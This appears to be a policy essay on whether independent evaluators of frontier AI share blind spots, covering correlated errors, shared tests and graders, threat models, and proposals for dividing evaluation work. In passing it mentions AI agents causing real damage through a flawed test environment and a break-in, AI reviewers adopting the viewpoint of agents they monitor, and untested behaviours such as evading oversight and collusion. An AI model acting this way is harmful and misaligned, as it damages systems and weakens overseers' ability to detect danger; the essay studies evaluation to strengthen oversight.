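Suppose n evaluators estimate the same quantity, such as how much a model would help a beginner make a virus. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance (the average squared error) by n. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The group is then only as precise as a smaller number of independent evaluators:

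effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent evaluators. Ten count as only about 1.6, and no number of evaluators can count as more than 1/r, or about 1.67. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives upper limits of this kind.

The formula describes the precision of an average, but in safety testing it often matters more whether anyone notices a danger. If three evaluators each miss a danger 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008).

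Now suppose that a shared assumption blinds all three in 15% of cases. To have the same overall miss rate of 20%, each must also miss about 6% of the remaining cases through its own errors. The chance that all three miss the danger is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15

The group therefore fails about 19 times as often, although each evaluator is as good as before. A hundred more evaluators with the same assumption couldn't bring the failure rate below 15%. But one evaluator without the assumption would halve it to 7.5%, even if that evaluator missed half of dangers for unrelated reasons. That evaluator only helps if someone acts on its warning, and people may dismiss the warning as a false alarm when every other evaluator found nothing.

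### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several people independently write versions of the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs.

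Each program succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

Four of the students had made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Working at two different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes, since in a preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both.

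Voting still helped a lot. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives failure rates of about 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one per million. The paper also reports that a NASA-led team found the same dependence in another set of programs.

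Programs written by AI systems show the same pattern. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to coding agents that used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. At least two of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many failures came from one geometrical mistake about circles, and some from an ambiguity in the specification. Here too, voting in threes reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131.

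These experiments show that separate organizations can't assume their errors are independent. AI evaluators also start from something like a common specification, the short list of dangers in developers' safety frameworks. Unlike the students, they talk to each other, share software and hire from each other, which probably makes their errors more alike. But they can also read and correct each other's published work.

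However, the numbers don't apply to AI evaluation. All the programs in the experiment answered the same question, and a carefully checked reference program supplied the right answer. METR and SecureBio mostly test for different dangers, and nobody has a reference answer for how dangerous a model is. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not even extend to other programs. There appears to be no published estimate of r for organizations that evaluate AI, so the 0.6 used above is only an illustration.

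### Access and test environments

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest case of a blind spot that outside evaluators shared, because their usual pre-release tests didn't cover the internal model that caused most of the damage.

Brundage and colleagues had written six months earlier that outside assessors typically couldn't see AI systems used inside companies. They also knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and found little outside work on whether safeguards are sufficient for a clearly defined threat model. Embedded evaluators have begun to look at internal systems, but only at companies that allow it.

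*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evaluators from a wide range of backgrounds are vital for finding blind spots, but that they need developers' permission. Needing this permission can influence all of them in the same way. METR admitted that this pressure affected parts of its Hugging Face report. This is direct evidence from one evaluator, but others that depend on invitations have the same incentive.

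There is also strong evidence that a problem in a shared test environment can affect several companies at once. Irregular's spokesperson attributed incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The Hugging Face break-in was unrelated. Irregular's mistake allowed models to do real damage, but no public evidence suggests that it led anyone to underestimate the models' abilities.

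### Threat models

If evaluators all imagine the same kind of attacker, they may all miss other kinds. The biology trials come close to having this problem, since most of them studied people with little training.

Developers' safety policies are also often vague about who might misuse their models. Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in 12 developers' policies for a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Magic, an AI coding company, was unusually specific, with one cyber scenario involving a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no particular attacker.

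This is good evidence that many assumptions are unstated, but not that companies share them. For example, Amazon's policy on weapons of mass destruction refers to non-experts, while Microsoft's also considers people with doctorates. Such differences could make companies' blind spots less alike, but they also make results harder to compare. If one company tests what beginners could do with a model and another tests what experts could do, two reassuring results don't confirm each other. Zhang points to a similar problem among six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social records. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence came from differences in what they chose to assess.

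In a larger study, *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for dangers that common tests leave out. They used an AI model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research or collusion between AI systems. They found only 31 about cyberattacks and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

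These zeros are easy to believe, because the questions came from six general benchmarks on subjects such as academic knowledge, common sense and social bias. The study shows that the most widely used public benchmarks of the time could not have replaced the few organizations that test for loss of control. It left out specialist tests like METR's tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test and Apollo's scenarios, so it is not evidence that nobody tests for loss of control.

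Tests designed for safety have a related weakness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behavior, and only 34% specified which risks they didn't cover. Many of these benchmarks concern bias or offensive content, so the percentages may differ for dangerous-capability evaluations.

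Language may be one shared blind spot. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave a small Llama model the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 across the 375 requests in the other five languages. Adding more evaluators would not have caught these answers if they all tested only in English. The experiment used one old model, machine translation and an AI grader, so it shows that the gap can exist but not how large it is in leading models.

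Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients. More testing on light-skinned people would not have revealed the problem.

### Questions, graders and software

The use of shared test questions is best documented in biology, where the leading American developers all cite SecureBio's tests. Nobody has publicly shown that an important error in those tests misled several companies, but the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam show that such errors are possible.

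Researchers have measured how strongly errors correlate for only one of these causes, AI graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the logical relationship between sentences, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%.

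Choosing graders from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 on two sets of questions, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strongest models voting alone, which were right 93.3% of the time on the same questions, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

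Neither study tested graders on transcripts of scheming or hacking, so the correlations could differ on such transcripts. METR's investigation at OpenAI gives some reason for concern, because the AI agents it used as reviewers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they reviewed.

METR, Apollo and the UK institute also all use the Inspect software, but there is no public example of a flaw in it misleading several evaluators.

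### Funders and staff

The evidence that funders cause shared errors is weaker. Funding is concentrated, but no case in the public record shows a funder changing a result. Funders more plausibly influence which dangers evaluators study. When Open Philanthropy asked for tests of AI agents or of catastrophic capabilities, it increased the number of those tests, and researchers studying dangers outside its calls had to find money elsewhere.

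The staff overlap in biology makes shared mistakes more likely but isn't evidence that any occurred. Active Site's trial cast doubt on written tests even though one of its leaders had helped write such a test. Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes in common without sharing an employer or talking to each other, so banning staff from moving between evaluators would not guarantee independence.

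### When agreement is not a warning sign

Evaluators may agree because they are right. If three of them find that a model can break into a simulated network, the best explanation is usually that it can. Agreement is a problem only when evaluators make the same error, and finding that error requires some way to know the right answer.

Measured correlation also depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent evaluators. A common baseline uses only each model's overall accuracy. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reports that language models looked strongly correlated against this baseline. When the baseline also accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

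Difficulty could have the same effect on evaluators. Suppose every evaluator catches the easy half of all dangers, and each independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each evaluator still misses 20% overall, but all three miss the same danger 3.2% of the time (0.5 × 0.4³), four times the 0.8% in the simple calculation. The public is equally exposed whether evaluators miss a danger because they share an assumption or because it is hard to detect, but when difficulty is the cause, better detection methods would help more than evaluators with different assumptions.

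Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a shared blind spot. Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own results. When they compared only OpenAI's models, questions that exposed a shared weakness looked hard, and the correlation nearly vanished. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. Similarly, if every evaluator misses a danger for the same reason, they could conclude that the danger is just hard to detect.

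The studies of AI graders partly avoid this problem by measuring difficulty separately. Kohli measured it by disagreement among people, which explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues measured it by the errors of weaker models, and adjusting for it left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on one of their two sets of questions. Difficulty therefore explains some of the shared errors in these two studies, but probably not most of them.

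Evaluation organizations also disagree often enough to show that their errors aren't perfectly correlated. For example, the UK institute and METR have each disagreed with Anthropic.

### What would be lost without one organization

A single point of failure is a person, organization, tool or funder that a judgment about danger depends on, with no substitute if it is lost or no check if it is wrong. The test is to imagine removing one and ask what would be lost and how soon someone could replace it. Nobody appears to have published replacement times, so the ones below are rough estimates, based where possible on how long similar work has taken.

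| Case | Remove | What would be lost | What would remain | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | METR | The main time-horizon series and its supply of new human timings | METR's public data and code, and companies' internal figures | Days to rerun the calculations, perhaps a year for new tasks |
| Biology | SecureBio | New expert questions and quick tests before release | Existing tests held by developers, and the UK institute's private questions | Weeks to rerun old tests, a year or more to write and check new ones |
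| Cyber | Irregular | Scores comparable across four developers, and open-ended tests on current products | Academic tests and the UK institute's networks | One to six months |
| Deception | Apollo | A specialist outside tester and its study of OpenAI's training | Developers' audits, the UK institute and Petri | Months for new scenarios, longer for similar access |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute | Public testing informed by secret intelligence, and Inspect's maintainer | The smaller American center, secret American work and the EU's new powers | Several years |
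| Hugging Face break-in | METR | The main outside account of how the agents reasoned | OpenAI's report and CrowdStrike's technical checks | One or two months, if OpenAI agreed |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic | The outside team with the broadest known access | Accenture and SecureBio | Three to six months, if Anthropic agreed |
| New evaluators | Coefficient Giving | A major source of money for new tests | Governments, other donors and AI companies | Perhaps a year or two |

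The UK institute would probably be the hardest to replace, because a successor would need money, security clearances, experienced staff and developers' trust. SecureBio comes next, since few other people can write its tests. Irregular would be easier to replace, judging by how quickly academics and the UK institute have built new cyber tests.

METR appears in three rows, so its closure would do more damage than any single row shows. The public would lose a measure of AI progress, an experienced investigator and Anthropic's best-placed outside critic at the same time. If METR's staff found jobs at other evaluators, some of this work could resume quickly, but developers would still have to give those evaluators access.

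Two smaller losses have already happened. Apollo shifted away from testing current models, and Anthropic left the UK institute out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. The second loss lasted only one release, but it shows how quickly a developer can exclude an evaluator that is still operating.

A developer's refusal could affect several evaluators at once. If OpenAI stopped giving outsiders access to its unreleased models, METR, Apollo, Transluce and SecureBio would all be unable to examine them, however much money and expertise they had. The European Commission's new power to demand access might limit the damage.

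Imagining an organization's removal is also a poor way to judge how much damage its mistakes could do. People who use METR's time horizons would notice if it closed and look for a substitute, but they might keep using its results for years if its estimates of human working times were badly off. Irregular, too, looks fairly replaceable in the table, yet a single mistake there affected several companies.

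Several developers already hold the Virology Capabilities Test, so they could keep using it if SecureBio disappeared, but any mistake in its answers would affect all of their evaluations. A second set of questions from different authors would reduce both risks.

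## Whether a few trusted bodies should do this work

A second set of virology questions would protect developers against mistakes in the first, but it would also take up scarce experts' time and give more people access to sensitive material. The case for a few strong evaluators is that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of a second opinion, at least for the most dangerous subjects.

### The case for a few strong bodies

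Dangerous test material gets harder to protect as more organizations hold it. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of leaking its questions. Over ten years, a single holder has an 18% chance of a leak. With five holders, the chance of at least one leak is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The 2% is invented, but the risk would also be lower with fewer holders at any other rate.

However, much useful test material isn't especially dangerous. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that a large share of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, because testers can measure, for example, how well a model troubleshoots a laboratory method. Even if harmless questions can add up to a guide to the hard parts of making a weapon, and developers could train on them if they leaked, each team could keep its own questions private without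 handing them to a central body. The danger of leaks therefore justifies concentrating only the small core of material that would help an attacker.

Qualified people are also scarce, and spreading them over many organizations could leave each one with too few to do good work. The best objection is that concentration helps keep them scarce, because people learn to write these tests mainly by working for someone who writes them. A Fortune article (2026) argued that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies that build it, and that legally requiring outside verification would gradually build expertise elsewhere. But training a virologist takes years and models improve within months, so scarcity is a better argument for concentration over the next two years than over the next ten. The argument is also stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, where academics released two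 new exploit tests within about a month.

Common tests let governments and customers compare models. Even scores on the same test can be hard to compare. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks while Anthropic used all of them, and Anthropic averaged its scores over 5 attempts for one model and 25 for the next. A single tester could remove such differences.

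Comparable scores can still be wrong, and a second party rarely checks them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected public results for 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and 98.2% had results from only one party. A single tester could correct its tests over time. Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997, revises its tests and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. But real crashes show whether a car safety test measures the right thing, and AI evaluators have no similar record for biological weapons. Comparable scores also don't require a single tester, because several organizations could follow the same procedure.

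Finally, a strong evaluator could refuse terms that a small nonprofit has to accept. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. With many interchangeable evaluators, a developer can pick the one that objects least to such terms.

Suppose five evaluators each miss a particular danger 20% of the time, independently. If all five publish, the chance that nobody reports the danger is 0.03% (0.2⁵). If the developer instead sees all five drafts and releases only the most favorable, the chance that the released report misses the danger is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Extra evaluators make the public safer only if the developer can't choose among their findings.

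Size doesn't guarantee bargaining power, though. The UK institute has a large budget and the backing of ministers, but Anthropic still left it out of testing Claude Mythos 5.1. A body with a legal right of access, like the European Commission, is much harder to exclude, but a law could give the same right to ten bodies. Evaluators could also bargain together without merging. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes could negotiate access for outside evaluators, which would let governments see the contracts.

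### The case against

Consolidation removes the disagreements that reveal mistakes. If one body wrote every biology test, there would be no other results to compare with its own. Defenders of concentration can reply that extra evaluators don't help if they share the same assumptions, and that poorly qualified newcomers would add false alarms. Those are good reasons to choose competent evaluators who think differently, but they don't justify having only one.

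A small group is also easier to capture, which happens when the people it is supposed to check, or a single school of thought, come to shape its judgments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns of "industry and ideological capture" because evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples of industry ties that the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard doesn't adequately cover. The standard's question about employment covers only work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The standard doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, whereas the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. During METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, one evaluator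 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still answer no to the employment question. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI later chose Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

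Banning everyone with such ties would exclude many qualified people, and new evaluators would have conflicts of interest too. Booz Allen, a large defense and technology contractor that Curi mentions as an evaluator of AI systems, has its own clients to keep. But a developer would find it harder to influence several evaluators with different clients and backers than to influence a single one.

Critics who worry about ideology usually object that people concerned about catastrophe decide which tests exist. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that lawmakers decide which risks need regulation and that evaluators only apply the criteria. This would make the choice of risks more accountable but also more political.

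The main weakness of a single government body is that it depends on political favor. New ministers can cut its budget or change its mandate, and both the British and American institutes have already changed their names and priorities. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that falling public spending could make such an institute a "single point of failure", and recommend evaluators with varied funding to guard against this.

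In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists criticizes the American framework for testing the most capable models for relying on the public's "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify. It also objects to combining the jobs of setting standards and checking models against them, because this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. It wants federally funded research centers to assess the standards. Secrecy makes outside checks even harder. The government released 132 pages about the framework after a records request and a lawsuit, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed it only "very partly".

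Private evaluators also depend on goodwill, from developers and donors, and ministers at least answer to voters. But a government may be unwilling to use its power. A White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them. If a single state evaluator worked for officials with that view, it might find a danger and the officials might not act on it.

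A small group of specialists may also neglect risks outside its interests. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) mentions bad mental health advice and nonconsensual sexual images, harms that AI already causes and a virology test can't detect. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that even mandatory audits can miss what matters. It cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

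The reply is that virologists shouldn't be expected to judge hiring software, and that people do better work within their own specialty. This is right as long as there is still money to test for other harms and nobody takes a good result on biological weapons to mean that a model is safe in general. A broader system is also possible. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover emerging social problems, such as addiction to AI, alongside misuse, unintended behavior and information security.

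### Does evaluation put the burden of proof on the public?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI object to relying on outside evaluation, however many evaluators there are. They argue that companies should have to show that their work won't cause a catastrophe, but can now continue unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability, so a model may be dangerous even if evaluators find nothing wrong. These critics also think evaluation takes money and talented people away from campaigning for binding laws.

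However, this burden of proof comes from the law, not from evaluators. Companies can generally sell a product unless the law forbids it, and someone has to persuade lawmakers to change that. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is both safe and effective, and they need trials to show this. A similar law for AI would increase the demand for good tests, and evaluators' findings may help persuade lawmakers that such a law is necessary.

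The critics are right about what happens when the evidence is unclear. The developers that added biological safeguards as a precaution in 2025 accepted the burden of proof in those cases, but they did so voluntarily, and a company under more competitive pressure might not accept it.

Consolidation could make this problem worse if people took a single official evaluator's silence as approval. The UK institute has tried to prevent this by stating that it doesn't designate any system as safe. Only a rule about who must provide evidence, and what happens if they don't, would move that burden to developers.

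### The Belfer Center study

The critics' complaint that evaluations have no consequences became easier to assess on November 18, 2026, when Harvard University's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

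They then narrowed these down in two steps:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Adverse findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific, proportionate company response on public record | 154 |

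For 25 of the significant-risk findings, the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The other 86% of these findings had no such response.

Governments didn't respond much more often. The study found a documented policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one of these involved binding action.

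Companies may have acted on some of the 154 findings that make up the 86%. Evaluators often share their findings privately before publication, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes they will, and a company may fix a problem without announcing it. The study would count OpenAI's fix for the refusal gap that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra only if OpenAI itself documented the fix and credited the finding. A company might also have good reason to do nothing, for instance if the finding was wrong or the company had already withdrawn the model.

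If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth. A government can't rely on outside testing to make models safer if it can't find out whether companies act on the results.

These figures alone don't support having fewer, stronger bodies. They combine government institutes with academics and private evaluators, so they can't show whether companies respond more often to large or official bodies. If companies answered the UK institute far more often than they answered academics with equally serious findings, that would support concentration.

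The study supports binding duties more strongly. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Casper had already worked to strengthen oversight, having helped write the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. But the study's numbers fit its conclusion, since more evaluators would produce more unanswered findings if companies had no duty to answer. Companies' own rules don't make up for the lack of binding duties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

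*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a developer could publish a response alongside an evaluation, stating which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and who is responsible. A law requiring this would impose a fairly small duty and would let researchers check whether companies kept their promises, instead of searching for public responses as the study did.

### Three ways to divide the work

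Thurnherr and colleagues match the evaluator to the test instead of choosing one kind of evaluator for every test. Their memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers four ways to develop a test. A government institute can write it alone or with contractors, someone can fund an independent organization to write it, or an AI company can write it.

Whether to leave a test to a few trusted bodies depends mainly on the risk and the method. The criteria for the risk are how rare the expertise is, how secret the information is, how urgent the test is, and how strongly the writer's incentives favor preventing the harm. The criteria for the method are how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily someone else can verify it. Decision-makers first ask who can write the test, then which of them would be fast and independent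 enough.

The memo works through three examples:

| Test | Important features | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Classified information, rare skills, deep access to the model | Government institutes |
| Whether a model helps people use public information to make biological weapons | Rare skills, but probably no classified information | Several independent organizations, and possibly AI companies |
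| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, tested without deep access | Skills available inside and outside government | Several independent organizations, and possibly AI companies |

So even within biology, the criteria favor concentration for some tests and several writers for others. Their main weakness is that they aren't weighted. If only SecureBio can write a test quickly but a slower team would be more independent, two officials could apply the same criteria and choose different teams. The memo predicted that trials with human participants would be fairly cheap to develop, but few of the "several organizations" could afford to run one as large as Active Site's.

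Brundage and colleagues propose many private auditors under one overseer, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that has supervised financial auditors since the corporate scandals of the early 2000s. This overseer, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", would set standards with government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Staff who moved between a company and an auditor would have to wait before working on related audits.

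Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the highest, they examine enough of the organization to rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and say the leading companies should reach the second soon. The top two aren't yet feasible. A reader who knew that an audit was only at the first level would be less likely to mistake it for proof that the company had hidden nothing.

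This proposal gives one overseer the power to decide who is competent to audit but leaves the testing to several organizations. If the overseer required every auditor to use the same flawed method, they would all make the same mistake, so auditors would have to be free to choose some of their own tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measurements instead of just checking the ones a company has picked.

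Some recent laws and bills would create multiple licensed bodies, an approach that leaves even more to the market. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that a verification should cover only the tested version of a system in a stated use. For example, a model might need an independent check before an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not before someone uses it to draft emails. Limiting verification in this way prevents a company from advertising one narrow result as proof that all its products are safe. It also creates a lot of repeat work, because each new version needs its own review.

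Licensing alone doesn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient body, so someone else would have to assign the work or compare the results. None of the three designs would change the Belfer Center's figures unless companies also had to respond to evaluators' findings.

### Lessons from credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when a few evaluators take money from the companies they rate. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue most of the world's ratings of how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the bond's issuer usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

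More competition among rating agencies can make credit ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch took business from Moody's and S&P, those two agencies' ratings became more generous and less accurate at predicting default. Issuers could choose which agency to hire, so an agency that was too strict risked losing business. For AI, this suggests that preventing developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators matters at least as much as the number of evaluators.

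AI evaluation differs from credit rating in several ways, some of which make AI evaluation look better. METR refuses payment for evaluations, and most developers can sell a model without an outside evaluator's approval. Many investors, by contrast, could buy only highly rated bonds, so a top rating was worth a lot of money to an issuer. If a law required frontier developers to get a favorable evaluation from a licensed body, they would have a similar incentive to look for a lenient one.

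Other differences make the AI case look worse. Bonds default often enough for investors to work out which agencies are accurate, but comparing AI evaluators this way would mean waiting for a series of catastrophes. A rating agency can rate many companies from their public accounts, while an AI evaluator usually needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. The rating agencies also had thousands of corporate customers, although a few large banks brought them much of their mortgage business. AI evaluators depend on only a handful of important developers, so an evaluator that offends even one could lose a large share of its access.

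### Central storage with separate tests

Some of these arguments can be reconciled by concentrating only the dangerous material. A secure body, perhaps a government institute, would store it, while several teams decided separately what to test. For biology, this might work as follows:

1. Three teams each write their own threat models without seeing the others' work. At least one studies skilled attackers.
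2. Each team writes tests based on its threat models. Where a test needs classified or especially dangerous details, cleared specialists at the central body add them.
3. The central body gets access to the model and runs every test on the same version, along with a small common set that makes scores comparable.
4. The teams interpret the results separately, and then publish their disagreements as far as security allows.

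Parts of this already have precedents or detailed proposals. Longpre and Appel propose that many independent researchers look for flaws in AI systems and send standard reports to one coordination center, which would pass each report to every affected company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of proprietary models requires protecting both sides' secrets. With such protection, a team could test a model without learning the developer's secrets or revealing its own test questions.

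The design would address one cause of shared errors better than hiring more testers would. The students whose programs failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment all worked from one specification. Teams with separate threat models would work from different specifications, so a mistake in one wouldn't automatically affect the others. The teams would still have to avoid hiring the same few virologists, which may be impossible at first.

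The central body would remain a weak point because it could lose its funding, refuse to run a test that embarrassed the government, or leak everything at once. A second storage site in another country would protect against the first two problems, but with the 2% annual risk used earlier, it would raise the chance of a leak over ten years from 18% to 33%. That may be too high a risk for the most dangerous material. The central body could also defeat the purpose of having separate teams by rejecting an unusual threat model as unrealistic. The teams should therefore be able to publish a safe summary of any test it refused to run.

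Governments could try the first step now, since threat models require much less work than a full set of tests. The results would also give a rough idea of how many dangers every team had missed. The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate the total, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many they catch twice. Suppose one team lists 20 plausible routes to harm, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different routes between them, so they have probably missed about five. If the teams think alike, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low.
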